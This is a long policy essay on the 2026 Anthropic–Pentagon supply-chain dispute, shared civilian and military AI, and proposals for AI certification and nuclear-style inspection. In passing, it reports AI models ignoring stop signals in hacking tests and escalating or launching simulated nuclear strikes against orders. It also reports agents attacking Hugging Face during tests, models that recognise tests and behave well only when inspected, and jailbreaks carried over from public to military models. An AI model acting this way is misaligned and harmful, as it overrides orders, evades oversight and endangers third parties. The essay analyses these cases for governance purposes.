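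The Pentagon held that the law should set the limits and that no supplier should have a veto over military decisions. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, so the two sides were arguing mostly about who should decide. Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations, later claimed that Anthropic had expected the military to call for permission in real time whenever it wanted an exception. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

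Hegseth told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal just as Anthropic's relationship with the department collapsed. OpenAI said the deal allowed its models to be used for all lawful purposes but ruled out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. It planned to enforce this partly by running the models in the cloud with its own safety filters. Amodei told employees that these protections were "safety theater", but he was not a neutral judge because OpenAI was a competitor.

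### What the government did

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's term or be designated a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers through which an enemy might sabotage military systems. Although that label would imply that Claude was too risky for the military to use, he also threatened to treat it as indispensable and use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply it without restrictions.

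Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even on civilian work. He signed the formal decision on 3 March.

Civilian users felt the effects within days. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees the safety of American power reactors, rejected a request to use Claude. The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. None of these organisations was involved in the dispute over weapons and surveillance. When civilian and military customers depend on the same supplier, civilians can also lose access to a tool because of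 a dispute over the terms of military use.

### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that the Pentagon had used two different laws against the company, so it challenged the designations in two courts.

In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's actions in March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, had given the company no chance to respond first, and had misused a law about covert sabotage. Michael weakened the government's case when he emailed Anthropic about a new contract on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

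The other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., which refused in April to suspend the second designation. At that point, according to MeriTalk, contractors could not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon but could use it elsewhere, and other government agencies could keep using it.

On 25 September the Washington court ruled two to one for the Pentagon. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a company that openly enforces its own limits is not the sort of risk the law was written for.

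The majority's two judges had also worried about the technology itself. At a hearing in May, one called the model "still unpredictable" and the other called it a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Unpredictability is a good reason to be cautious about using any large model in a weapon, but it is a poor reason to exclude only Claude, which the government had conceded in California was no riskier than other "black box" models. The contract dispute is a better reason, since a military might reasonably avoid a supplier whose terms it expects to break, but it could do that by buying from someone else.

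On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling would let the government punish companies for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain, while the California ruling protects Anthropic's business with other agencies. Neither court had to decide whether Claude is reliable enough to control a weapon.

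### How the two versions differ

Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic provides for national security work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes several differences between Claude Gov and the commercial product.

| | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| **Refusals** | Declines some sensitive requests | Tailored to government work, so it declines fewer |
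| **Live monitoring** | Can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene | Records risk scores that Anthropic cannot see, and cannot intervene |
| **Control after delivery** | Anthropic can adjust the safeguards around the model | Anthropic cannot see the prompts, change the model or shut it down |
| **Usage terms** | The standard policy | Fewer restrictions, but with the two disputed limits |

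The least visible difference is in the weights. Developers usually make a specialised version by fine-tuning, which means training one of their existing models a little more on selected examples. This is much cheaper than starting again, and the new version keeps most of what the original learned, including its mistakes.

### How one flaw can reach both sides

A model may tend to ignore evidence that it should stop, as Mythos 5 did in the hacking tests of 2026. Fine-tuning it on intelligence reports would not necessarily remove that tendency, because few of the reports would involve a decision to stop. A hospital and an army that use versions of the model could then have the same problem. An attacker could also use the public version to find instructions that defeat its protections, then try them on a military system.

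Commercial models carry some unwanted tendencies into military settings. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which five off-the-shelf models played national leaders in a simulated world. All five tended to escalate conflicts, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear action, although peaceful actions were more common. A 2025 study of 12 newer models found that some launched simulated nuclear strikes against orders, and that better reasoning did not solve the problem.

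These were role-playing exercises with models that are now well out of date, so they are weak evidence of how often a current model would escalate in a real command centre. They are better evidence that a model can show a dangerous tendency in military work without any military training.

Fine-tuning can also create new flaws. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* warns that a system repeatedly adjusted for one setting may get worse in others, even ones its original training covered. A model that recognises vehicles in a forest might misidentify them in a desert. In that case, the civilian version could be safer than the military one.

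Civilian and military customers may not get fixes at the same time. Anthropic has to supply a replacement model to the Pentagon because it cannot update one already running there, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test the replacement before use. This testing is sensible, but a flaw could remain in the military version after Anthropic has fixed the commercial one. In the meantime, Anthropic could use a filter to block some dangerous requests to the commercial version, but Claude Gov's monitoring cannot block anything. Developers may be even slower to learn about flaws that an army discovers, since the army may keep them secret and the EU's AI Act would not require it to tell the developer.

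### Contract terms and physical barriers

Anthropic's two limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude were purely contractual. The company had no technical way to enforce them and could not directly see what the military did with the model. If an officer had used Claude to choose targets for an autonomous weapon, Anthropic would probably have learned of it from a newspaper or a whistleblower, if at all.

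Nuclear material is harder to misuse unnoticed than an AI model, because power-station fuel needs more processing before it can go into a bomb and inspectors may notice that some is missing. Physical measurements can also help inspectors check weapons. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors under a 1987 treaty told apart two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. An inspector has no comparable way to tell whether a copy of Claude has been sorting maintenance records or choosing targets. Computer logs could help, but the user controls them.

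A contract still has some force because it gives honest officials a rule to follow and lets the company sue or refuse to renew if it discovers a breach. The Pentagon evidently thought the terms mattered, since it fought hard to remove them. But a contract depends on the customer's willingness to obey it, and the Pentagon could threaten to force the company to supply the model anyway.

Training a model to refuse certain requests is a stronger barrier than a contract, because a user has to get round the refusal instead of just ignoring a clause. It is still a weaker barrier than the need for an enrichment plant, because a clever prompt can defeat some refusals and a user with access to the weights can train the model to stop refusing.

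The government's main fear was that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, as Michael warned in a memo supporting the designation. The court found it undisputed that Anthropic did not have the access to do this. The government then put more weight on the possibility that Anthropic might hide sabotage in a future version, though the Pentagon decides when to install new versions and can test them first. Anthropic's main weakness was that it had not kept enough control over Claude to enforce its limits. If it had, the government's fear of interference would have been much more reasonable.

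### Who decides how safe is safe enough?

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) object to letting AI companies set the standard at all. They base this on how engineers judge nuclear plants and other systems whose failure can kill people. Before anyone can call such a system safe, society has to settle on a risk threshold, the level of risk above which somebody must act. Engineers then check whether the system meets it.

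Their role model is Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the wartime bomb project and later on commercial nuclear power. He suggested an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks people accept in everyday life, and a much lower target for designers. He thought technical experts in a democracy should measure risks and let institutions that answer to the public decide which ones to accept.

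Khlaaf and Myers West argue that, because governments have not agreed on acceptable risks from AI, AI companies choose their own and use a supposed arms race with China to justify lower standards. The companies also borrow terms such as "safety case", which in engineering means a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Khlaaf and Myers West call this "safety revisionism" and want general-purpose models to meet the same standards as other defence and safety-critical systems.

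Military decisions about AI safety could affect civilians who never deal with the military, because civilian safety standards are sometimes based on military ones, and vice versa. If armed forces rush to accept a poorly tested AI model, a hospital or power company may later treat that decision as a precedent.

The argument is strongest for weapons and other systems where a single failure can kill. The Pentagon tests Claude by comparing its answers with those of people and earlier models. Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as a safety threshold, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. A model could make fewer mistakes overall than an analyst and still repeat the same error at a hundred bases on the same day, which no analyst would do.

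Starr's approach is harder to apply to a general-purpose model. Engineers can estimate how often a reactor's cooling pump will fail because they know what the pump is for, but nobody can give a single failure rate for a model that both writes emails and plans air strikes. Regulators would have to set a threshold for each use, and the one for office work could be fairly lenient.

The paper is less convincing when it accuses supporters of "AI safety" of working to speed up military adoption. Anthropic did sell to the military, but it also lost business by insisting that its model was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. The dispute still supports the paper's main complaint, because a company and a government department negotiated in private over what an AI model was safe enough to do in war, and Congress had set no threshold.

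### Shared data centres in wartime

*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation* proposes a boundary based on what a system does. Special oversight would apply to systems that help select targets or advise on the use of force, if they depend on modern AI that brings particular risks, such as unpredictable escalation. A general-purpose model would come under these rules when an army used it for targeting, but a university could still study the same model freely. The paper warns that without a clear boundary, governments might restrict civilian research and absorb civilian researchers into defence programmes, perhaps without telling them clearly.

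This boundary would do little to protect the buildings where the models run. Under the laws of war, an object becomes a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. The test covers how a building is used as well as what it was built for. If an army runs its targeting software in a commercial data centre, an enemy may be entitled to attack the building even though most of its customers are shops and hospitals.

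The attacker must still take precautions and must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. But it is unclear how heavily the loss of computer services should weigh in that comparison, and lawyers disagree about whether data counts as a civilian object. If a hospital's records disappear and patients die a week later, an attacker may argue that nobody could have predicted the deaths.

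In March 2026, during the war with Iran, drone strikes damaged Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, disrupting services for ordinary customers. These customers had no practical way to find out whether a military was using the same buildings.

Running military AI in separate facilities could make civilians safer. The laws of war already require governments to keep military targets away from civilians as far as feasible, and American cloud companies run isolated facilities for classified work. Moving military AI into such facilities would be easier than developing a separate military model, because the developer could install a copy of its existing model there. The move would not guarantee protection, since an enemy might not know or believe that the remaining sites were civilian. It also would not limit military computing, because a government could move civilian work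 elsewhere to free up capacity for military use, much as imported uranium could free India's own supply for bombs.

### The case for selling to both

Armed forces have a strong reason to want commercial models. Governments led the development of nuclear weapons, but private companies lead in AI, and a defence ministry would struggle to build equivalent models by itself. The American government's conduct supports this. Hegseth told Anthropic that Claude had "exquisite capabilities". In April, while the government was defending the designations in court, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency had started using Mythos.

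Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the California court gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. Thayer works for the America First Policy Institute, which supported the Pentagon in court. The concern is legitimate, because a commander can't stop mid-battle to ask a lawyer what the usage policy means. But it better supports settling the terms in advance, or choosing another supplier, than punishing a company that states its limits openly.

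Selling the same model to civilian and military customers might also make military systems more reliable. Millions of civilian users will find faults that a small group of military testers would miss, and the developer can correct them for everyone in the next version. Training a model to follow instructions more faithfully is equally useful to both groups. This is plausible, but nobody has shown how much of the benefit remains when a military adapts a model for work that few civilians do.

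Civilian protections can also hinder the work of civilian agencies. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic worked with the agency and its contractors to enable suitable access. Because the agency is civilian, the useful distinction in this case was between a trusted expert and an anonymous member of the public, who might ask the same question about a disease for very different reasons.

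## The 2023 proposal to certify countries' oversight of civilian AI

Armed forces now buy the same models as hospitals and banks, but one prominent proposal would still govern civilian AI separately from military AI. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation to check how well each country regulates its AI companies. Countries that passed would stop importing AI products from countries that failed. This is probably the strongest case for separation, because it is meant to make civilian AI safer without waiting for governments to agree about weapons.

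The 2023 proposal defines AI as civilian unless a government directly controls its construction and wants it for sensitive work, such as military operations or intelligence. But it also bases the distinction on the "application context", meaning what people use the AI for. The two definitions conflict when a company builds a model and an army uses it.

### Why they would start with civilian AI

In 2023 companies were building most of the leading models. Trager and colleagues cite estimates that American companies invested about $47 billion in AI in 2022, and the US government about $3 billion. They therefore expected serious risks to appear first in civilian AI. The break-ins of 2026 fit this prediction, although outsiders would be less likely to hear about a similar accident at a military laboratory.

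They also thought civilian rules were feasible. Governments were already drafting them, and industries such as aviation had international systems that AI regulators could copy. Companies may also be easier to control than governments. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that even a country with no leading AI companies can fine a multinational billions of dollars, whereas governments often break treaties.

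Arms control, by contrast, is slow and often fails. Trager and colleagues warned that countries behind in an arms race may have the strongest reasons to neglect safety. They did not think military AI was less dangerous than civilian AI, and they wanted work on military AI to go on at the same time. But in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack expected military and intelligence systems to need "a distinct regulatory approach".

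The proposers hoped that civilian rules would eventually influence military ones. Armies depend on civilian technology, so making it more reliable could make some military systems more reliable. People might also start to judge military AI by civilian standards, and regulators would gain experience with monitoring methods that they could later adapt for armed forces.

### How certification would work

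Trager and colleagues call their proposed body the International AI Organization (IAIO). *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) had already used a nearly identical name for a body that might eventually make binding rules and enforce them. The 2023 version would leave enforcement to governments:

1. A group of countries agrees on minimum safety standards.
2. Each country writes the standards into its own law, and a national regulator applies them to companies.
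3. The IAIO checks the country's laws and whether its regulator can enforce them. If both are good enough, it certifies the country, not the individual companies or models.
4. Certified countries ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries.
5. Certified countries can also refuse to export advanced chips and other AI inputs to uncertified ones.

The standards might require national regulators to license training runs above 10^24 operations, companies that train large models, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Before training a model, a company would have to tell its regulator what data and hardware it planned to use, and the model would need a risk assessment. Within civilian AI, the rules would therefore be largely hazard-based.

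At 400 trillion useful operations a second per chip, 1,000 chips would reach the training threshold in about a month. But two data centres with 900 chips each could together reach it in about 16 days, and neither would need a data centre licence. Trager and colleagues suggested that regulators watch for companies that split their training runs in this way. They also wanted to adjust the threshold as algorithms improved. A company that discovered a much better algorithm would want to keep it secret, but regulators might be able to estimate the improvement from the computing power the company used and its models' test scores.

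Some small countries couldn't afford a competent AI regulator. If such a country's government asked, the IAIO could monitor companies there, and the government would keep the power to punish them.

*International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack, 2024) describes a basic form of enforcement, in which each government decides whether to restrict trade, and a strong form, in which a country must put the restrictions into law before it can get a certificate. Governments often fail to punish rule-breakers because each would rather let another bear the cost. If the restrictions were already law, they would apply automatically unless governments changed the law. However, if a large market such as the United States left, other countries might follow and the strong form could collapse.

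Trager and colleagues think these restrictions would be compatible with world trade law, which allows measures to protect safety if they aren't arbitrary or disguised protectionism. An excluded country would probably argue that the restrictions were both arbitrary and protectionist.

### Why they preferred aviation to the IAEA

Trager and colleagues modelled the IAIO on three existing bodies. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets standards for aviation, and the International Maritime Organization (IMO) does the same for shipping. The third, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), deals with money laundering.

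| | What it checks | What can happen to a country that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| **ICAO** | How well a country oversees aviation | Other countries ban its airlines |
| **IMO** | Whether a country follows shipping standards | Foreign ports detain its ships or turn them away |
| **FATF** | A country's laws against money laundering and how well they work | It goes on a public "grey" or "black" list |
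| **IAEA safeguards** | Nuclear material, which inspectors check themselves | The agency's Board reports it to the UN Security Council |

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) describes the first three as somewhat more intrusive than bodies that only set standards. The three are still much less intrusive than the IAEA, whose inspectors enter nuclear plants.

Secrecy was one reason to avoid the nuclear model. An international inspector who examined the most advanced AI companies might learn how to build their models and take that knowledge home. Under the proposal, American regulators would inspect American companies and Chinese regulators would inspect Chinese ones. The IAIO might still need some secret knowledge to set good standards. Trager and colleagues suggest that a government could sometimes recommend a standard without explaining the technical reason, but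 admit this would persuade fewer people.

They also considered the Security Council too political and too slow for AI. The nuclear powers share an interest in stopping other countries from getting the bomb, but they have no such agreement about AI, in which the United States and China are rivals.

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) raises another objection to the nuclear model, arguing that the model distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. Such rules would suit an AI tool that diagnoses cancer, since medical regulators already exist. It is less obvious which sector's regulator would be responsible for a general-purpose AI model that breaks into another company's computers.

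Trager and colleagues cite aviation's safety record as evidence that certification can work. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, the year governments founded the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown enormously. ICAO deserves only part of the credit, because aircraft and navigation also improved. Trager and colleagues themselves attribute much of the safety to national regulators, airlines and airports.

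### A company in an uncertified country

Suppose a company designs insulin pumps with an AI model trained in its own country, which has no certificate because its regulator rarely enforces the rules. Certified countries refuse to import the pumps, even if the pumps work perfectly. The company loses its main export markets, and its country may also find it harder to buy advanced chips.

The company then has a reason to lobby for a better regulator. Its government could hire more staff and apply for a certificate, or ask the IAIO to monitor companies on its behalf. The government might also get foreign help, as Kyrgyzstan did after an ICAO audit in 2016 found a serious safety problem. Experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States helped to train people there. Once the IAIO certified the company's country, the company could export its pumps again.

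But the company might find it easier to switch to a model trained in a certified country. The proposal is inconsistent about whether this would be enough. One passage requires only that any AI used to develop a product was trained in a certified country, which would let the pumps in. Another allows only products whose supply chains lie entirely within certified countries, which would keep them out. The looser rule would remove the pressure on the government to improve its regulator, while the stricter one would punish a company that had done nothing wrong.

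Customs officers would also struggle to tell which model had designed a pump. Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical goods. Officers might have to rely on records, as buyers of sustainable timber rely on audits that trace the wood from forest to shop. Because timber can be weighed, those audits may catch a company that claims to have sold more certified wood than it bought. A similar check would not work for a model, because one model can help design any number of products.

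### The same model in a state laboratory

Suppose the country is certified and its defence ministry then copies the model to a military laboratory. The company's earlier safety tests still apply to the model it built. Under one of the proposal's definitions, the model is no longer civilian because the ministry is using it for a military purpose. Under the other, it is still civilian because a company built it, but the civilian regulator probably couldn't get into the laboratory to supervise it.

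If the laboratory trains the model further, the new version falls outside the rules under both definitions. If this version broke into a hospital's computers during a hacking test, the IAIO could still correctly certify that the country regulates civilian AI well.

The pump company might also start using the new version. The looser import rule would then accept its pumps, because the laboratory had trained the model in a certified country. To close this gap, the rule would have to require a civilian regulator's approval of the model itself, as well as the country's certificate.

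Other rules might still apply inside the laboratory, but outsiders would have trouble finding out. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* finds no binding standards for how armed forces design, test or deploy AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) left out defence partly because governments often don't publish their military rules, so a researcher can't tell whether a rule is secret or doesn't exist.

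### Could a government relabel a project?

A government could take a civilian project out of the system by putting it under the defence ministry. India was similarly free to decide which of its reactors were military. The IAIO would have no right to enter the laboratory to check whether the project was really military.

A relabelled company would work only for the defence ministry and so lose its other customers. A government that wanted to build a powerful model before its rivals might accept that loss, and such a government is also the most likely to rush the safety tests.

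Trager and colleagues suggest a registry that records who owns advanced chips and where they are. If 10,000 chips disappeared from civilian data centres, other countries might at least ask where they had gone. But the registry is optional, and it wouldn't show what a military laboratory was doing with the chips.

Two of the 2023 authors have since paid more attention to military AI. In a 2024 article, Emery-Xu and colleagues, including Trager, warn that national standards are hard to enforce against secretive defence establishments and sometimes exempt them. They conclude that limits on the spread of advanced AI may have to come first.

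Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) later included military and intelligence systems in their analysis, in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They assume that future treaties may have to cover even very secret uses of AI. They think that after a few years of serious work, governments could verify rules about computing in data centres, but could still verify rules about AI in weapons only to a limited extent.

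In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) suggests that preventing a war might require credible evidence that countries aren't diverting civilian AI resources to military use. The 2023 proposal included no check against such diversion.

### Would certification catch an accident in time?

Certification alone would be too slow. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for six days, and an audit of the American regulator the year before wouldn't have stopped them. Either the national regulator or the company would have to notice the problem.

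Trager and colleagues expect national regulators to act faster than an international body. The regulators' licensing rules might also catch a dangerous model in tests before its release. But the 2026 intrusions happened during such tests, so a licence would have helped only if it had also required companies to isolate their test machines.

Even a respected regulator can miss a serious fault. The US Federal Aviation Administration approved the Boeing 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. China and many other countries grounded the plane before the United States did. Certifying the American regulator would have given those countries false reassurance about this plane.

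Other countries can still protect themselves after an accident. In 2015 Britain stopped flights to and from Sharm el-Sheikh in Egypt after a Russian airliner from there crashed in the Sinai desert. Trager and colleagues use this example to show how one government can act at once and others can follow. AI would be harder to keep out, since people can use a foreign model over the internet and may already have a copy on their computers.

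In a 2025 report, Harack and colleagues called certification "indirect" verification, because the international body relies on a national regulator instead of inspecting companies itself. Governments would probably prefer this for their own companies, since it protects their secrets, but they would get less reliable information about other countries' companies. The report doesn't choose between certification and an agency with its own inspectors.

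### Do the reasons of 2023 still hold?

Private companies still lead in AI, but armed forces can buy the most advanced models, so these no longer stay in civilian hands. Emery-Xu and colleagues also doubt that the companies' lead will last, since governments may try to catch up once they see how powerful the technology is. ICT4Peace (2026) points out that most current approaches to AI governance assume data centres stay civilian and identifiable, but armed forces have started to use commercial cloud services in their operations. A regulator that licensed a data centre hosting military work might have authority over only some of the work inside it.

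Individual countries and the European Union have been able to make rules for civilian AI, and the EU can now fine companies that fail to assess the risks of their most advanced models. An international system has been much harder to create. Trager and colleagues wanted governments to agree on its structure within six months of a summit, and pointed out that 52 governments had negotiated the agreement behind ICAO in about a month in 1944. No such organisation exists for AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported that the search for a single global institution had already faded and that many people expected several overlapping ones instead.

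Arms control for military AI is still slow. The Global Challenges Foundation (2025) notes that the UN talks on autonomous weapons have produced no binding agreement and that the main declarations on military AI are voluntary. The UN's broader discussions of military AI are still informal, and GCSP's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) reports that the great powers are reluctant to make rules together. This slow progress is a good reason not to delay civilian rules, but it doesn't show that those rules can ignore military customers.

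The hope that civilian rules would influence military AI is now more plausible in one respect. If a company must fix a dangerous fault before selling a model to the public, an army that buys the same model gets the fix too. But the army can remove the filters around the model, train it further or negotiate looser terms. Civilian rules are therefore more likely to improve the model an army buys than to limit how the army uses it.

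## How nuclear-style inspection would have to change for AI

Under certification, each country would inspect its own AI companies. An international agency with its own inspectors would rely less on national regulators, which partly explains why people keep proposing an "IAEA for AI". But an agency that copied nuclear safeguards closely would look for missing material, pay little attention to accidents, and let the United States and China decide which of their sites it could visit.

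### What the proposed agencies would do

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes two institutions that would support each other. An International AI Agency would set standards for training the largest models, check whether companies follow them, and help other countries benefit from AI. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that meet the agency's standards. A country that lost access couldn't rely on a stockpile for long, because chips go out of date within a few years.

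The agency would start by comparing what companies publish with what they promised to publish. Remote checks would come later, and visits to data centres last. Belfield thinks the agency would probably consist of American allies and exclude China, because of the rivalry between the US and China, Chinese anger over chip export controls, and fear of Chinese spying. That would make the agency easier to set up, but it would have no inspectors in China, the country whose AI worries American officials most.

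Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, takes no position on whether the world needs such an agency. The paper looks at 24 tools that the IAEA uses and asks whether each has an equivalent for AI. It discusses three of them in detail:

- **A database of public information.** The IAEA's software collects news, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day, and analysts throw out what is irrelevant. Krawec rates an AI version highly feasible, because researchers could build it without anyone's permission.
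- **Voluntary reports.** Some governments tell the IAEA more than they have to. AI companies already publish some information about new models and could add incident reports and test results. Krawec rates this moderately feasible.
- **An itemised inventory.** Nuclear plants list all their nuclear material. A data centre could list its chips, memory and networking equipment. Krawec rates this least feasible, because it needs an organisation with the power to demand the list.

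The tool closest to nuclear accounting is therefore the hardest to introduce. The easiest needs no inspectors, but it would still depend on people knowing what to look for. The IAEA's software searches for keywords that people choose, and foreign analysts missed Iraq's enrichment magnets because nobody thought to look for them.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is much stricter. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if companies build it with anything like today's methods. The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000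 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility.

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations to train as MIRI's proposed ban would allow. MIRI's inspectors would therefore enforce a halt, while Belfield's would help companies keep building larger models. MIRI's draft puts the United States and China in charge at first. A related draft, *Article III* from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a conference of all member countries.

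| | What it controls | Who checks | Military computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Belfield** | Large training runs and advanced chips | National regulators, then an international agency | The checks are designed around companies and their data centres |
| **Krawec** | Nothing directly, since the tools gather information | Researchers at first, and perhaps an international body later | The reports come from companies, so military work would appear mainly in public sources |
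| **MIRI's draft agreement** | Training runs, clusters of chips and some research | American and Chinese inspectors, and a technical body | The training limits bind governments as well as companies |

*A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that governments can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

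### Counting computing instead of plutonium

Because copying a model leaves nothing missing, inspectors would have to count the computing that produced it.

Suppose a company wants to train a model with 10^26 operations, which Belfield describes as the usual threshold for extra scrutiny. Each of its chips can do 10^15 operations a second but achieves only 40% of that in practice, partly because chips spend time waiting for data. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second, one chip does about 3.5 × 10^21 operations in 100 days, so the company needs about 29,000 chips to finish in that time.

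A site with 29,000 chips is hard to hide because it draws roughly 40 megawatts, assuming each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. But an inspector who counted every chip and checked every log would learn only how large the training run was, not whether the company was building a tutor for schoolchildren or a planner for air strikes, so this kind of inspection suits a hazard-based rule.

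Unfortunately, the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. MIRI's draft uses an older estimate of three times. The difference adds up quickly:

| Years from now | Operations needed at sixfold gains | Chips needed for 100 days at sixfold gains | Chips needed for 100 days at threefold gains |
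|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 29,000 | 29,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4,800 | 9,600 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 800 | 3,200 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 130 | 1,100 |
| 4 | 7.7 × 10^22 | 22 | 360 |

At the sixfold rate, 16 chips would be enough after a little over four years. MIRI's draft would let people keep a cluster of that size, but no larger, without monitoring. The projection is rough because it assumes that the gains continue and work equally well for small training runs. It also estimates how many chips someone would need to match an existing model, while the best model of the day might still need a huge data centre.

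Training compute is a less certain guide to which models need inspection than it used to be. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that some of these advanced the frontier. A rule that began at 10^26 would have missed them, although the EU's threshold of 10^25 may not have. Kaplan added that public estimates of the computing behind Claude had typically been too high, so a regulator who relied on them could have been wrong about which models the rule covered. Belfield had warned in 2024 that large improvements in algorithms would weaken the case for these institutions.

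*Keep the Future Human* (Anthony Aguirre, 2023) proposes an agency modelled on the IAEA that could lower the threshold as algorithms improve. To keep up with sixfold annual gains, an agency that started at 10^26 would have to go below 10^24 within three years. It would then supervise many more organisations, most of which have no interest in building the most powerful models.

MIRI's draft would also restrict research into better algorithms and use interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence to check compliance. It estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. The restrictions might slow algorithmic progress, but someone would have to track what those people work on, and the American consultants of 1946 expected people to hate that kind of supervision.

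The amount of computing is still useful for deciding which models to examine first. It can't show whether a model is dangerous.

### Testing models instead of looking for diversion

Belfield quotes the IAEA's duty to ensure that its help does not further "any military purpose", but gives the AI agency the duty to ensure that nobody develops or deploys frontier AI "in an unsafe or insecure manner". Inspectors would then check whether a model is safe and secure rather than whether it serves a military purpose, so they could fail a bank's model and pass an army's.

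IAEA safeguards don't cover reactor safety. Belfield seems to think they do, writing that the agency monitors the safety and security of power stations to check that they comply with safeguards. An "IAEA for AI" that could prevent accidents would need powers that governments have refused to give the IAEA.

Accidents should fall within the scope of AI inspection. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review that recommends a conditional safety treaty, covers unreliable systems and loss of human control as well as cyber attacks and weapons.

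Inspectors would have to test how a model behaves as well as what it can do, because a test of hacking skill alone would not show how the model uses that skill. A model that is good at finding flaws in software might do so only when its operators want it to, or it might attack a stranger's computer to finish a task.

A model's behaviour is hard to measure because results depend on the situations that testers invent. The UN's scientific panel found that leading models are getting better at recognising tests, so a model might behave well only during inspections.

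The tests can be dangerous too, as the break-ins of 2026 showed. An agency that demanded more hacking tests would have to make sure the test machines could not reach the internet, or it might cause the accidents it was meant to prevent.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal, draws more on nuclear safety and weapons procurement than on safeguards. Government agencies would sort models into hazard levels, much as the US Department of Energy sorts nuclear facilities, based on what each model could contribute to weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks and loss of control. Each level would have its own required protections. The agencies would have to publish the levels within six months. That deadline looks optimistic for loss of control, since researchers still can't reliably predict it.

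### Covering military sites

The IAEA lets the United States and China choose which of their nuclear sites to open to inspection. If an AI agency did the same, the two leading AI powers would have the most freedom to keep inspectors out.

There are two good reasons for AI inspections to include military sites. An accident in a military laboratory could harm civilians too, and an exemption would let governments avoid the civilian rules by relabelling projects as military.

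Under MIRI's draft, each government promises not to exceed the limits on training and not to let anyone else in its territory exceed them, so the limits would also apply to its armed forces.

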